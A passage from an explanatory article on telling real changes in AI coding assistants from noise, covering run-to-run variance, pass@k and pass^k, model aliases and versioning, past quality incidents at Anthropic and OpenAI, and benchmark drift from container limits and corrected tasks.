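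The paper's main figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores. Counting them raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, so a few rule-breaking runs can make a system look noisier as well as better.

### Unstable tasks behind a steady average

A benchmark score can stay almost still while many of the individual results change. Let p_i be the chance that the assistant passes task i on a single attempt. If each task passes or fails independently of the others, then over N tasks

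standard deviation of a run's score = (1/N) × √( p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_N(1 − p_N) ).

A task that the assistant always passes or always fails adds nothing to the sum. A task that it passes half the time (p = 0.5) adds the most, 0.25.

Suppose an assistant has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks in a 500-task benchmark, independently of the others, and the outcome of the other 300 is certain. The standard deviation of its score is then √(200 × 0.25)/500, or 1.4 percentage points, close to the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Two identical runs would disagree on about 100 tasks, a fifth of the benchmark, but most of the gains and losses would cancel, and the scores would usually differ by 2 points or less. A tester who compares the lists of failed tasks from two dates should therefore expect many changes even without drift.

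Yang and colleagues compared two runs of the model MiniMax M2.7 on Web-Bench, a benchmark of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each. One run used ordinary error messages, and the other added a tool that gives the model feedback after a failed first attempt. The first-attempt pass rates differed by 1.6 points (18.0% and 16.4%), but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. For a second model, GLM-5, it was 104 of 820 (12.7%).

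They count all of these changes as noise because the tool acts only after a first attempt has failed. That reasoning holds only until the first failure in a project. Each task builds on the code from the previous one, and the agent abandons a project after failing the same task twice. If the tool prevents that second failure, the agent goes on to later tasks it would otherwise never have tried. Some of the 113 changes may therefore be due to the tool.

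The projects in which the tool was switched off are a cleaner comparison, and their results also varied a great deal. In one project, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50% in the first run to 0% in the second. The rule about abandoning projects makes the noise look worse, because an agent that fails the third of 20 tasks also loses the remaining 17. Gains and losses therefore do not cancel out as they would if the tasks were independent.

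In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open models write C++ programs for 851 tasks, three times per task, and checked whether the programs made memory or arithmetic errors when run. Each model's error rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points between the three rounds. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' higher error rate compared with human programmers is not due to sampling chance. That is reasonable for a claim about a model's overall rate, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether the next program will be safe, because the same overall rate can come from different programs failing each time.

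### pass@k and pass^k

Two further measures make this hidden instability visible. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. With m runs, of which task i passes c_i, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them as

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c_i, k) / C(m, k)

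where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The first fraction is the share of possible selections of k runs in which every attempt failed. The second is the share in which every attempt passed.

The ten invented tasks from the first section show how this works. Three runs give three possible pairs. The four tasks that passed every time each add 1 to both measures. The two that passed twice have at least one success in every pair but two successes in only one pair, so each adds 1 to pass@2 and 1/3 to pass^2. The two that passed once each add 2/3 to pass@2 and nothing to pass^2. The two that never passed add nothing to either. Averaged over the ten tasks, pass@2 is 73% and pass^2 is 47%, compared with a pass rate of 60%.

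The further apart the two measures are, the more the outcome depends on luck. Two extreme cases with the same pass rate make this clear:

| Assistant | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half the tasks, never passes the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Passes every task half the time | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

If an update turned the first assistant into the second, the pass rate would stay the same, but anyone relying on the assistant would notice the difference at once.

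Real agents lie between these extremes. In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the harness R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The larger model Devstral-2, in the other harness, was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The biggest gain from retrying was at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym rose by 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, which shows that temperature 0 did not make attempts identical.

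pass@k matters to someone who can retry and can tell which answer is right, for instance by running tests, while pass^k matters to someone who lets the assistant work unattended. Ouyang and colleagues left pass@k out of their main experiments because developers rarely keep asking until one answer works, and because a single score for the whole benchmark can hide how much the answers to each problem vary. Reporting pass^k alongside pass@k addresses most of the second objection.

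### Measuring the noise in one day

Published figures give a rough idea of what to expect, but noise depends on the model, the harness and the tasks, so testers need to measure their own. The design used by Bjarnason and colleagues is easy to copy on a smaller scale:

1. Write down the model name, effort level, harness version, prompts, time limits and machine allowance, and change none of them during the day.
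2. Run the whole task set several times, finishing one run before starting the next. Begin every attempt in a fresh container, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. For each attempt, save the code, the log, the time and one of three results: pass, fail or no usable answer. The third is needed to calculate responsiveness.
4. Put some of the saved code through the grading tests again. If a verdict changes, part of the noise comes from the tests.
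5. Calculate the average and standard deviation of the run scores, and count how often each task passed.
6. Compare the first half of the runs with the second half. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this for 156 further runs with a larger model, and the averages agreed to four decimal places. A clear gap would suggest that something changed during the day.

For step 5, take the run scores r_1 to r_m and their average r. The standard deviation is

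s = √( [ (r_1 − r)² + … + (r_m − r)² ] / (m − 1) ).

The invented runs scored 60%, 50% and 70%, so s is 10 points. With so few runs, s is not very reliable. If the run scores follow a bell curve, which fitted 11 of the 12 setups that Bjarnason and colleagues checked, a measured standard deviation of 1.5 points leaves this much doubt about the true value:

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
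|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 to 9.4 points |
| 5 | 0.9 to 4.3 points |
| 10 | 1.0 to 2.7 points |
| 20 | 1.1 to 2.2 points |

Testers who can afford only three runs can get a better estimate from the individual tasks. pass^2 estimates the average of p_i², so pass@1 − pass^2 estimates the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is what the formula for the standard deviation needs:

predicted standard deviation = √( (pass@1 − pass^2) / N ).

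For the invented runs, this is √((0.600 − 0.467)/10), or 11.5 points, not far from the measured 10. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the prediction is fairly precise even with three runs, because every task contributes to it. It assumes the tasks vary independently, so it doesn't account for anything that affects a whole run at once. If the scores of ten or more runs vary far more than predicted, the tester should search the logs for a cause that affected many tasks together, such as a server fault or a slow hour.

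If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s = 1.5 points, two identical runs will differ by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but slowly. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent.

Runs from a single day give only a minimum estimate of how much identical runs differ. Adding more runs that day won't reveal date effects, such as a server fault that lasts all day and shifts every run by the same amount.

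## Finding out what changed in the service

When scores from two dates differ by more than noise, something has changed in the test or in the service. Testers can inspect their own test setup, but they have to rely on the provider's documentation and the pattern of failures to identify changes in the service, because one product name covers several layers that the provider can change at different times.

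### What can change under one name

Providers offer both finished products, such as Claude Code, and an API, which lets a tester's own program send requests to the model. Some changes affect only the product, so testing through both helps narrow down the cause.

| What the provider changes | What an outsider would notice |
|---|---|
| Weights | Different style, length, refusals and errors, in every product that uses the model |
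| Target of an alias | The same signs, starting on the day of the switch; looking up the alias gives a new model ID |
| Number format | Slightly different word choices and perhaps a slightly lower score, with every name and setting as before |
| Routing of requests to servers | Some requests go wrong while others are fine, and the share varies by hour or by user |
| System prompt (the product's standing instructions) | A change of manner, such as shorter replies, in the product but not through the API |
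| Default reasoning effort | Faster replies, fewer tokens and more mistakes on hard tasks, unless the tester sets the effort |
| Memory handling | Normal results on short tasks, but forgetting and repeated work in long or resumed sessions |

The number format is the hardest of these to check. A provider can save memory and computing time by storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. The coarser rounding changes some of the model's word choices, but ordinary rounding does too, so a few odd answers don't show that the format has changed.

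System prompts, default effort and memory handling belong to the harness, which changes far more often than the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source harnesses, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

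With only 50 tasks, chance typically moves the score of a single run by 4 or 5 points, so the harness may have become somewhat better or worse without the study detecting it. The growth in tokens is much easier to see. A tester who records tokens and tool calls along with the score may spot a harness update that the score alone would not reveal. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that declines most often followed changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context, and that every example they traced had passed the project's automated checks. They also report that users who notice a decline after an update usually blame the model.

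### Which names stay fixed, and for how long

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one version whose weights and configuration don't change. Older IDs contain a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the short form claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated version. IDs from the 4.6 generation onward have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but refers to a fixed version.

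Claude Code has its own aliases. The settings "sonnet" and "opus" select the latest model of each line, according to *Model configuration*, a copy of the product's documentation. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that returns the model ID behind an API alias, and testers should save that ID with every run.

OpenAI's *Changelog* shows how often the model behind an alias can change. OpenAI added chat-latest, an alias for the model currently used in ChatGPT, to the API on May 28, 2026, and pointed it to a new version on June 24, August 6 and October 7. Anyone who tested it in early June and again in early July compared two different models.

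| Provider | Names that stay fixed | Names that can move | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated IDs; all IDs from the 4.6 generation on | Short names of older models; "sonnet" and "opus" in Claude Code | 60 days before retirement |
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | gpt-5.6, chat-latest | 6 months before retirement; 3 months for specialised variants such as Codex models; possibly only 2 weeks for previews |
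| Google | Stable names, such as gemini-3.5-flash, which "usually don't change" | Names ending in "latest", such as gemini-flash-latest | 2 weeks before retiring a preview or moving a "latest" name |

The notice periods come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from the model pages of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI may shorten its periods for safety or legal reasons. Except for preview models, the notice is long enough for a retest after one month, but a longer study can lose its model partway through. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in its ID, and OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5 on December 11. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons, and hopes to make old ones available again at some point. It also publishes an earliest retirement date for its current models, usually a year after release, which a tester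 can check before starting.

An old test script can also stop working while the model stays the same. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026, rejects any request that sets a temperature. A tester who switched to it with a script that sets one would get no answers from the model.

The service around a model can change while the model ID stays the same. Anthropic says it may update the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the sampling software. If a model starts to behave differently under the same ID, Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a fault in how the service encoded images for them. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A coding assistant that uses screenshots to check its web pages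 could have scored higher after the fix, under the same model name.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou published the best-known comparison of a model across dates, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. They compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. They knew the versions differed and wanted to find out how.

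For the coding test, the researchers used 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. They asked for code only and submitted each whole reply to the site's automatic judge. They called a reply "directly executable" if the judge accepted it, meaning that it was valid Python and passed the tests. The share of GPT-4's replies that were directly executable fell from 52% to 10%.

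Most of the June replies failed because of their formatting. The June version put a line of three backticks before and after its code, which chat programs use to display code in a box but which is not valid Python. Chen and colleagues later removed everything that was not code and tested the replies again:

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
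| Code only | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

After the extra text is removed, the 42-point drop becomes an 18-point gain. That gain is only nine problems out of 50, too few to be confident that the June version wrote better code, but there is no evidence in these figures that it wrote worse code.

Another of their tests shows the opposite effect. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June when used with a question-answering program that could read replies only in a certain format. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the program could not read it. Both results depend on the software that reads the reply, so testers should save the raw replies and grade them again before drawing conclusions about a model.

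The paper's first version also reported a steep decline in mathematics, based on asking whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They also tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. In their view, neither version could test for primes, and only the usual guess had changed.

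Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4 still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Always answering "prime" would now score only 50%, but the result does not necessarily contradict the critics, because the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while the revised test drew composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that recognised those by their last digit and called every other number prime would get all 500 primes and about 337 composites right, and score 84%.

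The match doesn't prove that the March version worked this way. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. They found that it handled numbers divisible by 2 or 5 correctly but wrongly said 4,323 was not divisible by 3. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so its score of 51.1% is about what it would get by always giving the same answer.

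The critics did not discuss another test, whose results are harder to explain away. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. When told to work step by step, GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time in March and 35.2% in June. Its answers averaged 2,163.5 characters in March and only 10 in June, so the June version had evidently skipped the steps. Without that instruction, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%, so the March version's lead came from following the instruction to write out its work.

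Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. They say a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that the developer doesn't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and mostly shapes how the model uses those capabilities. They conclude that the paper shows changed behaviour but gives no evidence of lost capability.

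It is fair to read the coding result as a change in behaviour rather than capability, because stripping the backticks restored the score. The same explanation is plausible but unproven for happy numbers. A tester could check it by finding a prompt that makes the June version write out its steps, then comparing the scores. If the June version did as well as the March version, only its behaviour had changed. If it did worse under every reasonable prompt, lost capability would be the better explanation, although another prompt might still bring the capability back. Narayanan and Kapoor note that fine-tuning can also suppress a capability. A change in behaviour alone can still break a company's software, for example if the software can't handle backticks in the replies.

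Chen and colleagues also compared a change with the noise, which few studies did at the time. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the change between March and June was real.

Headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. The programmer Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, also doubted the decline and suspected that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. Willison complained instead about the lack of release notes, which left developers unable to know what had changed.

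### Server faults in August and September 2025

Two years later, users of Claude made similar complaints, and this time the service did have faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the postmortem, an engineering report on what went wrong, that Anthropic published in September 2025. Three faults overlapped:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them.
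- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28, and for Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's program for a chip, disturbed the step that finds the most probable tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The Decoder reported in *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* that Claude users saw odd characters and broken code. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one Sonnet 4 fault began on August 5 and grew worse from August 29 until Anthropic fixed it on September 4. Anthropic opened the incident only in September, about a month after that fault began.

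A fault that affects 16% of requests can be hard to see in a score. Suppose each task takes one request, and a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to produce a correct program. The pass rate then falls by 0.16 × 20, or 3.2 points, but two identical single runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by that much. An agent that makes 30 requests per task is more likely to encounter the fault. If the router chose a server independently for each request, 99.5% of attempts would include at least one misrouted request.

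Anthropic explained in the postmortem that the routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some testers could therefore have gotten much worse results while others, using the same model at the same hour, saw nothing unusual. Extra runs from one account would not have revealed this, because they might all have gone to the same servers.

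Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, in passages quoted in *Anthropic*, Willison's blog post about the postmortem. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read when looking for examples.

The faults affected the API as well as the chat product and Claude Code, so comparing Claude Code with the API would not have exposed them, but comparing hosts might have. Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to a summary of *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Sending the same tasks to the same model through two hosts on the same day can show whether a problem lies with one host's servers.

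### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Opus 4.6 to three changes in Claude Code. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster at medium effort. Users saw a message in Claude Code about the change and could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic made high effort the default again on April 7.

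The second change, on March 26, affected memory. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic's servers also keep a copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, and discard it after a period of inactivity. If a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, since the server would have to process the whole conversation again anyway.

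A bug kept deleting the model's reasoning at every later turn of the session. The model continued working without the reasoning behind what it had already done, so it forgot things and repeated itself. The deletions also made the temporary copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which linked the instruction to a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

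For someone who tested Opus 4.6 on March 1, March 31 and April 12 with an up-to-date copy of Claude Code, the dates work out as follows:

| Date | Default effort | Memory bug | Length limit | Through Claude Code | Through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | High | No | No | Starting level | Starting level |
| March 31 | Medium | Yes | No | Somewhat worse at the default effort; forgetful in sessions resumed after an hour | Same as March 1 |
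| April 12 | High | No | No | Same as March 1 | Same as March 1 |

A tester who used Claude Code only on March 1 and April 12 would have found only noise and might have dismissed the complaints, although the product had been worse for more than five weeks in between. Someone who tested on March 1 and March 31 could have correctly reported a decline, and someone who tested on March 31 and April 12 could have correctly reported an improvement. The same comparisons through the API should have shown only noise, so testing both Claude Code and the API would have suggested that the product had changed rather than the model's weights.

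The decline on March 31 also depends on how the tester worked. Setting the effort to high by hand would have cancelled the first change. The memory bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so a typical benchmark, which starts each attempt in a new session and runs it without a break, would have missed it however many runs it included. To catch such a fault, the task set needs some sessions that pause for more than an hour and then continue.

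The comparison becomes harder from April 16. A tester who had chosen "opus" in Claude Code instead of a full model name would probably have moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 at about that time. Opus 4.7 had a higher default effort, xhigh, and the length limit was added to the system prompt on April 16. The tester's runs on April 12 and April 18 would then differ in model weights, effort and system prompt.

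Anthropic had started to investigate in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the memory bug. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

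Some users found evidence in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that, over time, Claude did less research before editing and its reasoning became shallower. Both changes are consistent with lower effort and lost reasoning. Logs of ordinary work include the long, interrupted sessions that benchmarks leave out. But the work also changes from month to month, so the logs alone are not enough to establish that the service caused the shift.

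### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025 and found no single large cause. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), the company moved all its employees to the setup customers used, removed more than 60 switches that could make the service differ between users, and had engineers spend a week testing one possible explanation after another.

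OpenAI found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI took it out of service. A bug in the software that picks tokens made the model change languages mid-sentence, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions, or about one attempt in a 500-task run. OpenAI also evaluated every version of the Codex program from 0.40 on, along with two months of prompt changes, and found no decline.

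One finding was that a growing share of Codex sessions used compaction, OpenAI's term for replacing a conversation that nearly fills the context window with a summary and then continuing. Each compaction can lose details, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance falls as compactions add up within a session. Users could therefore get worse results on average even if the model hadn't changed, while scores on a benchmark of short tasks would have stayed level.

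OpenAI's inquiry missed at least one fault. Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced it to a security measure released in version 0.43 on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. On some computers, the programs that Codex started did not receive all of the user's environment variables, settings that tell a program where to find things such as software libraries. Those programs then switched to another method without a clear error message. The fault appeared only in the released version and only on certain setups, which may be why OpenAI's evaluations of every version did not detect it. Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

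The complaints often mix different problems. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several people describe Codex hanging or working only on and off, which is a loss of responsiveness.

### Did the companies make their models worse on purpose?

Many users suspect that companies secretly weaken their models to save computing power, for instance by switching to a less precise number format. The motive is plausible, since Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would bring more computing capacity online in the coming months, and InfoQ quotes the company calling computing power an industry-wide constraint.

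Anthropic and OpenAI have both denied the rumour that they deliberately degrade their models. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in its 2026 postmortem it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. OpenAI issued a similar denial in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor report that when people took the paper on GPT-4 as proof of the rumour, Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting deliberate degradation.

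Users were right in 2025 and 2026 that Claude had become worse, and Anthropic's tests were slow to confirm it. But the published causes were bugs and product decisions, not secret changes to the weights. Most of this evidence comes from the companies under suspicion, which weakens it. Fitch's investigation is an exception, and it also found a bug.

The change of March 4, 2026 falls between the two positions. Anthropic knowingly gave users who kept the default slightly weaker results in exchange for speed, and lower effort also uses less computing power. But it announced the change, let users reverse it and left the model's weights alone, so it did not secretly degrade the model. The memory change drew more suspicion. One commenter quoted by InfoQ believed that Anthropic wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and that "latency" was an excuse. Anthropic said it aimed to reduce both delay and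 users' costs. Even if saving money was a motive, the damage came from a bug that made sessions more expensive.

Outside tests could settle part of the dispute. If a company lowered quality when its servers were busy, scores for the same model ID and effort setting should fall at busy hours and recover at quiet ones, including through the API. Given the noise Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, about nine runs at busy hours and nine at quiet hours, spread over different days, could reveal a 2-point difference. The tester would have to count timeouts separately.

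A hidden switch to a coarser number format should leave a lasting shift in how often the model picks each of two nearly tied words. To look for this shift, a tester could send the same short prompt a thousand times on each date, ideally through more than one host, and count the answers. The model's token probabilities would make this much easier, but OpenAI does not provide them for GPT-6 Astra. A software update can cause a similar shift, so the tester could detect a change from the counts but not identify its cause.

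Outside tests cannot show why a provider changed its service, and a test that finds no difference only limits how large a hidden change could be. To rule out deliberate degradation, an independent auditor would need the provider's records of which weights and number format each server used at each hour, and of the internal decisions behind every change. A company that keeps such records could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights behind each model ID and let the auditor check it against the running servers.

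## Keeping the test itself unchanged

A tester usually controls the containers, time limits, task files and grading tests, but these can still change between test dates because packages get new versions, websites move and benchmark maintainers correct mistakes.

### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's experiment with container allowances, published in February 2026 and described in the first section, began when the company's own scores did not match the official Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software has one setting for the amount it guarantees and another for the amount at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use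 could end an attempt. The leaderboard's hosting service allowed such spikes.

Three of the six settings that the engineers then compared show the pattern:

| Shutdown limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

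Tripling the limit prevented errors in 3.7% of attempts, but the score rose by only about 2 points, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limit prevented errors in a further 1.6%, and the score rose by almost 4 more points. Even if all of those attempts had passed, they would explain less than half of that rise. The rest came from attempts that could now use methods that need more resources. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code, while an AI model that programs the mathematics directly can still succeed.

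Anthropic therefore recommends two separate figures for each task, with the shutdown limit high enough to absorb spikes but low enough that any change in the score stays within noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. But a p-value of 0.40 doesn't prove that the extra memory had no effect, and a 2-point rise is as large as many of the changes testers hope to detect. When comparing scores from two dates, using the same limit both times matters more than choosing the ideal one. The effect of extra memory was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

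Time limits make the score depend on speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. If the provider's servers or the tester's internet connection are slower on the second date, more attempts will hit the limit and the score can fall, even if the model writes the same code. This may be why Anthropic's engineers saw pass rates vary with the time of day, but their evidence is anecdotal.

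The machine matters most when the benchmark grades speed. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the reference solutions (the known-correct answers supplied with each task) of three such benchmarks on several machines. Only 11 of 140 reference solutions in SWE-Perf still met the benchmark's own rule for a valid speed-up, compared with 39 of 102 in GSO and 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency. The typical SWE-Perf solution changed the running time by 0.03%, far less than the variation between repeated measurements, so a new machine could easily change whether it counts as a valid speed-up.

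### Packages and websites that change

Many testers freeze the environment by saving a container image, a complete copy of the installed software. Terminal-Bench 2.0 did this, but some of its tasks still changed because they also used the internet. The Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes for version 2.1 list nine tasks whose outside dependencies had changed since the benchmark's release, and Buchanan and colleagues count twelve.

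Such changes can also raise a score. In a task about fixing a document's layout, a faulty build left the grading program without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong solutions. After the build was repaired, the average pass rate fell from 53% to 37%.

Cutting off the internet during grading prevents some of this drift but causes errors of its own. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, worked with the published records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. They took 1,929 of its results on SWE-bench Verified and ran the grading tests again on the saved code, six times each, without internet access. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six new verdicts differed from the recorded one:

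- Nine came from two tasks whose tests fetch a web address, which the isolated containers could not reach.
- Seven came from one task whose official list of required tests had changed.
- Seven came from one task for no known reason, and did not recur on a second machine.

When Ding and colleagues used rebuilt container images instead, 16 verdicts (0.8%) changed. Testers should therefore save the finished image as well as the recipe for building it.

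None of these changes altered which version of the agent scored highest. But the winner had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87, so this is weak evidence that the ranking would hold for versions with closer scores.

The same experiment found almost no noise in grading. Only two of the 1,929 verdicts varied across three reruns under normal conditions, and cutting the processing power to a quarter of one processor changed only those two. Although an agent's work varies a great deal from run to run, regrading the same finished code should give nearly the same verdicts, at least on this benchmark. If many old verdicts change, the test has probably changed.

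### Corrected tasks

Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the help of AI agents, user reports and human reviewers, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the grading tests disagreed. Twelve had drifted, and eight had faults in the environment, such as too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one defect. The benchmark had gone through extensive checks before its release.

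The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, came out on May 6, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, the most of 19 combinations of model and harness. Anyone who tested that combination on 2.0 in April and on 2.1 in May could have reported a big improvement even though the assistant hadn't changed. Some of the gain may be noise, since the largest of 19 gains is likely to be partly luck.

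The order of the 19 systems stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order), and no system moved more than three places. Repairs like these can distort a comparison across dates much more than they distort a leaderboard, because a leaderboard depends only on differences between systems that took the same test.

Averaged over all systems, the pass rate rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Together, these changes would raise the average score on the whole benchmark by about 4.2 points, and five tasks account for 3.4 of those points. One of the five asks for a single file that works as both a C program and a Python program. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the original tests had been rejecting agents' correct solutions.

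The gains also differed between systems, so subtracting a fixed number of points cannot make the old and new scores comparable. The two weakest systems scored slightly lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak systems rarely solve them in either version.

Two teams can also repair the same benchmark differently. The AI company Z.ai had earlier released its own corrected Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its changes to the containers alone, such as installing a utility whose absence crashed the agent, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai edited the instructions to describe what the tests check, while version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Z.ai's edits can make tasks easier because they give the agent part of the answer.

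A tester can get a new version of a benchmark without choosing to. The second version of SWE-bench Pro, released on September 22, 2026, became the default and has a different harness and new container images. On Terminal-Bench, changing the harness alone can shift a score by 20 points or more, so someone who installed the default version of SWE-bench Pro in August and again in October should not compare the scores.

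### Why scores from different versions do not form one series

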